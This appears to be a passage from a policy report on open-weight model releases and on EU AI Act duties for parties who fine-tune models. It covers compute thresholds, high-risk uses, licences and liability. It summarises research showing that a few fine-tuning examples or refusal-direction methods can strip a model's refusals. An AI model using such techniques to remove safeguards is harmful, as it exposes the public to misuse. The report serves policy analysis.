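OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

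SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On these, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing. This is less reassuring than OpenAI's own result, because it puts the altered model only slightly below the High level. The evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also gave feedback on the study.

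The paper raises the main objections to its own findings. The team had a fairly small specialist training dataset and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get further. Some results were too noisy to distinguish models with similar scores. The team also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, since fine-tuning could have improved them too.

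A more basic problem with comparing a new model to existing ones is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose danger begins at a score of 60 and the best open-weight model scores 50. A developer could release one that scores 52 and call the added risk small. Four more releases could each add 2 points, and the last would reach 60 even though no single increase looked important. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. They also warn that if progress continues, even small open-weight models may reach the High level.

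### The argument over releasing weights

By autumn 2026, the dispute over releasing weights had become public and commercially important. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, describes Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as an advocate of more open American models and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as favouring caution. Each has a business interest in his position, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run models and Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private.

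Research is one of the strongest reasons to release model weights. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the weights to find refusal directions, and Guo and colleagues needed it to trace lost refusals layer by layer. Outsiders can also test a defence such as TAR only if someone publishes a model that uses it.

In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) names privacy, control and lower costs as the main reasons organisations adopt open-weight models. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records on its own machines, and no provider can retire the model the hospital depends on.

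The argument from competition is about power as well as price. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, considers preventing extreme concentrations of power the clearest case for open models. If only a few companies hold the best models, they decide who may use them and for what.

The case for withholding the weights of the most capable models is that their release can't be undone, whereas a developer that misjudges a closed model can correct the mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it.

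One company's decision to withhold a model achieves less if another company releases a similar one. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, argues that the popularity of Chinese models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Withholding a model that is well ahead of every open one can still give defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tools. That time may be short, because open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor*.

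Most of the benefits of openness don't require the best models. A hospital can sort its records with a weaker one, and researchers have learned a great deal about refusals from models with 8 billion weights, though some questions need larger ones. Competition is the exception, because an open model that is far behind does little to limit the power of the leading companies. But if a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the benefit to competition seems too small to justify an irreversible release while its safeguards remain this easy to remove. The case for release is much stronger when a worst-case test like OpenAI's shows that the altered model is well below that level of capability.

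## Who is responsible for a model after someone else fine-tunes it?

Suppose a European retailer downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on old customer-service conversations and puts the resulting chatbot on its website. The training weakens the model's refusals, and nobody notices. Under the European Union's AI Act, the retailer has duties for the chatbot, but it almost certainly doesn't take over the original developer's duties for the model. The Act also doesn't set a standard for how reliably an ordinary customer-service chatbot must refuse.

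### The one-third threshold

The Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the organisation that develops the model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. When another organisation fine-tunes the model, both have shaped the result, and the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle which of them must comply.

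The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. The Commission treats a modifier as the new provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, a category of danger specific to the most advanced models. Its indicator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training takes:

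compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and its initial pretraining covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. Suppose the retailer trains it on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, repeated three times. The last row shows a run with 100 examples of 200 tokens each, repeated five times.

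| | Tokens processed | Compute (FLOP) | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3 times as much |
| Threshold | 1.8 trillion | 3.5 × 10²³ | – |
| Retailer's fine-tuning | 15 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | About 1/120,000 |
| 100 short examples | 100,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | About 1/18,000,000 |

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples removed most of a model's refusals, so a fine-tuning run can do serious damage with millions of times less compute than the threshold.

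If the retailer doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For Olmo 3, the fixed threshold would be about a tenth of the threshold based on its actual compute, but still more than 10,000 times the compute the retailer used.

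The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". A company such as Cursor, which trained a trillion-weight model on a lot of extra code, has more reason than a retailer to calculate whether it has become a provider.

Even above the threshold, a modifier's duties usually cover only the modification. The modifier must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If the original model did not have systemic risk, the modifier would have no specific duty to restore its refusals.

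The answer may differ for a fine-tuning service. The Commission says control of the weights may be important in deciding who modified a model. The retailer controls the weights it downloaded, but a customer of a fine-tuning service never receives them. This suggests the service's owner could count as the modifier, but the Commission leaves that to be decided case by case.

### Is compute the right test?

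The Commission had practical reasons for choosing compute. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and an estimate within 30% is accurate enough. A relative threshold also avoids penalising people who modify large models, because training on the same data takes more compute when the model has more weights. Above all, the rule means thousands of small projects don't have to write documentation that few people would read.

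The main objection is that compute measures the size of a training run, not its effect. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and compute is a much worse proxy for refusals. Kim and colleagues' run on 50,000 Orca examples was far larger than Guo and colleagues' 100-example run but did far less damage to refusals.

The guidelines leave some room to look beyond compute, because the threshold is only an indicator and the Commission says it will always assess individual cases. If someone removed the refusals from a model with systemic risk, the Commission could argue that the risk had changed significantly, even if that took little training. But its FAQ describes the rule more narrowly, as applying "specifically" when a modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court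 of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

A regulator could instead require a refusal test before and after fine-tuning. That would catch the retailer's problem, but the regulator would have to specify the test requests, the judge that scores the answers, and how much change is acceptable. Automatic judges often disagree about the same answers, so a company that chose its own judge could pass by picking a lenient one. Compute is a reasonable way to decide who must document a model but a poor way to decide who should check its refusals, so the law could use a separate rule for those checks.

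### High-risk uses

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, so the one-third threshold doesn't matter here. Recruitment is a listed high-risk use, so if the retailer adapted its chatbot to shortlist job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, however little training that took. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text of this rule, which covers anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example without fine-tuning, in which a company builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs to a general-purpose system with a prepared prompt.

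A company can also become the provider of a system that is already high-risk by making a "substantial modification" to it. An unforeseen change to the system's risks or purpose probably counts. A change is unlikely to count if the original provider planned for it and covered it in the conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Schnurr illustrates the difference with a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Using it to judge employees for promotion, with new kinds of data and a feature that analyses videos, would probably be a substantial modification. Retraining it on the past year's applications is harder to classify, because its accuracy for different demographic groups could change even though the data is of the same kind. Lost refusals would raise a similar problem, because a provider might have planned for retraining without assessing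 how it would affect refusals.

General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare with. Schnurr finds it unclear, for example, whether an employer becomes a provider when its staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but still rank the candidates themselves. A strict reading could impose the full high-risk duties on many ordinary users. When Schnurr's paper came out in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

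Once a modifier becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must help the modifier comply. That includes sharing technical documentation, giving access for testing, and disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail. These would seem to include a tendency to lose refusals during fine-tuning. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

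A separate rule requires suppliers whose models become part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help they will give. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. It is unclear how this would work for the retailer, which may have downloaded the model without contacting its developer.

### What applies when

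The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment had been due to apply from August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers, and transparency rules for chatbots |
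| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems released before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

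The retailer's customer-service chatbot is therefore already subject to some rules. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the transparency rules on 2 August. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. Generated text also needs a machine-readable mark, and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) lists chatbot responses among the content companies should check. Neither requirement obliges a chatbot to refuse harmful requests.

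Fine-tuning could also bring an older system under the high-risk rules. A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that fine-tunes an older recruitment system in 2028 might lose this exemption. The Omnibus does not specify whether changing only the weights counts as a significant design change.

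### A ban that mentions refusal training

The Omnibus mentions refusals in one context, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies under the Act from 2 December 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification". The introduction to the Omnibus lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with filters and data cleaning.

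This matters for open-weight models that produce images. A company that fine-tuned one for advertising and accidentally weakened its refusals might be putting an unlawful system on the market, unless a filter or another safeguard still worked. The original developer's position depends partly on what counts as a significant technical modification. Training a model on ten harmful examples takes little money or data but can have a large effect, and the Omnibus does not specify which of these measures to use.

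### Licences and usage policies

A licence can restrict what the retailer does with the model even where the Act doesn't. The Commission's guidelines explain which licence terms count as free and open-source, because providers who use those terms are exempt from some documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk.

| Term in the licence | Can it count as free and open-source? |
|---|---|
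| Credit the original developer | Yes |
| Share modified versions under the same terms | Yes |
| Do not use the model where it would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights | Yes, if the limit is proportionate and non-discriminatory |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Buy another licence above a certain number of users | No |
| Do not redistribute the model | No |

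A developer may use the terms marked "No" but loses the exemptions by doing so. The retailer should therefore read the licence instead of relying on the word "open", and first check whether it permits commercial use. The guidelines allow developers to forbid dangerous uses, but they don't cover a term that requires everyone who fine-tunes a model to preserve its refusals. Such a term might not count as open-source, and it would be hard to enforce against somebody who trains a private copy.

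A fine-tuning service is better able to enforce its usage policy because it can check the data and the finished model before the customer can use it.

Because of the exemption from documentation duties, the retailer may get less information about the model. A provider that isn't exempt must give companies that build on its model information about the model's capabilities, limitations and acceptable uses. The developer of an exempt open-source model must publish information about its use and limitations, but doesn't have to give the retailer the full documentation.

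### Warnings and liability

American researchers proposed remedies early on. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a Stanford policy brief based on the ten-example study, recommended that:

- developers warn customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning
- policymakers encourage companies to share the tools that customers need to restore them
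- governments protect researchers from unnecessary liability when they test safeguards responsibly

The brief also argued that policymakers should focus on how people use models and on reducing the risks, instead of regulating open and closed models differently. If customers can fine-tune a closed model, its safeguards may be as easy to remove as an open model's. That was a fair reading of the evidence in January 2024, but it understates what a closed model's provider can do after the fine-tuning. The provider can screen the fine-tuned model's answers or shut it down, while nobody can recall downloaded weights.

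The proposal to warn customers has held up better. Henderson and colleagues imagined a company that fine-tunes a model for a school app without realising that this removes the model's safety measures. They warned that the company could be liable because it had relied on the original model being safe. The AI Act's duty to disclose known failures would help only if the app were a high-risk system and the rules for such systems already applied.

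The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, not liability law, so the retailer could be free of a model provider's duties and still face a claim from someone its chatbot harmed. The guidelines don't settle how a court should divide the blame between the retailer and the original developer. There is a good argument for giving the retailer the first duty to test, because it chose the training data, knows who will use the chatbot and can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. That argument is weaker if the developer knew that ordinary training could destroy the refusals and didn't warn anyone.
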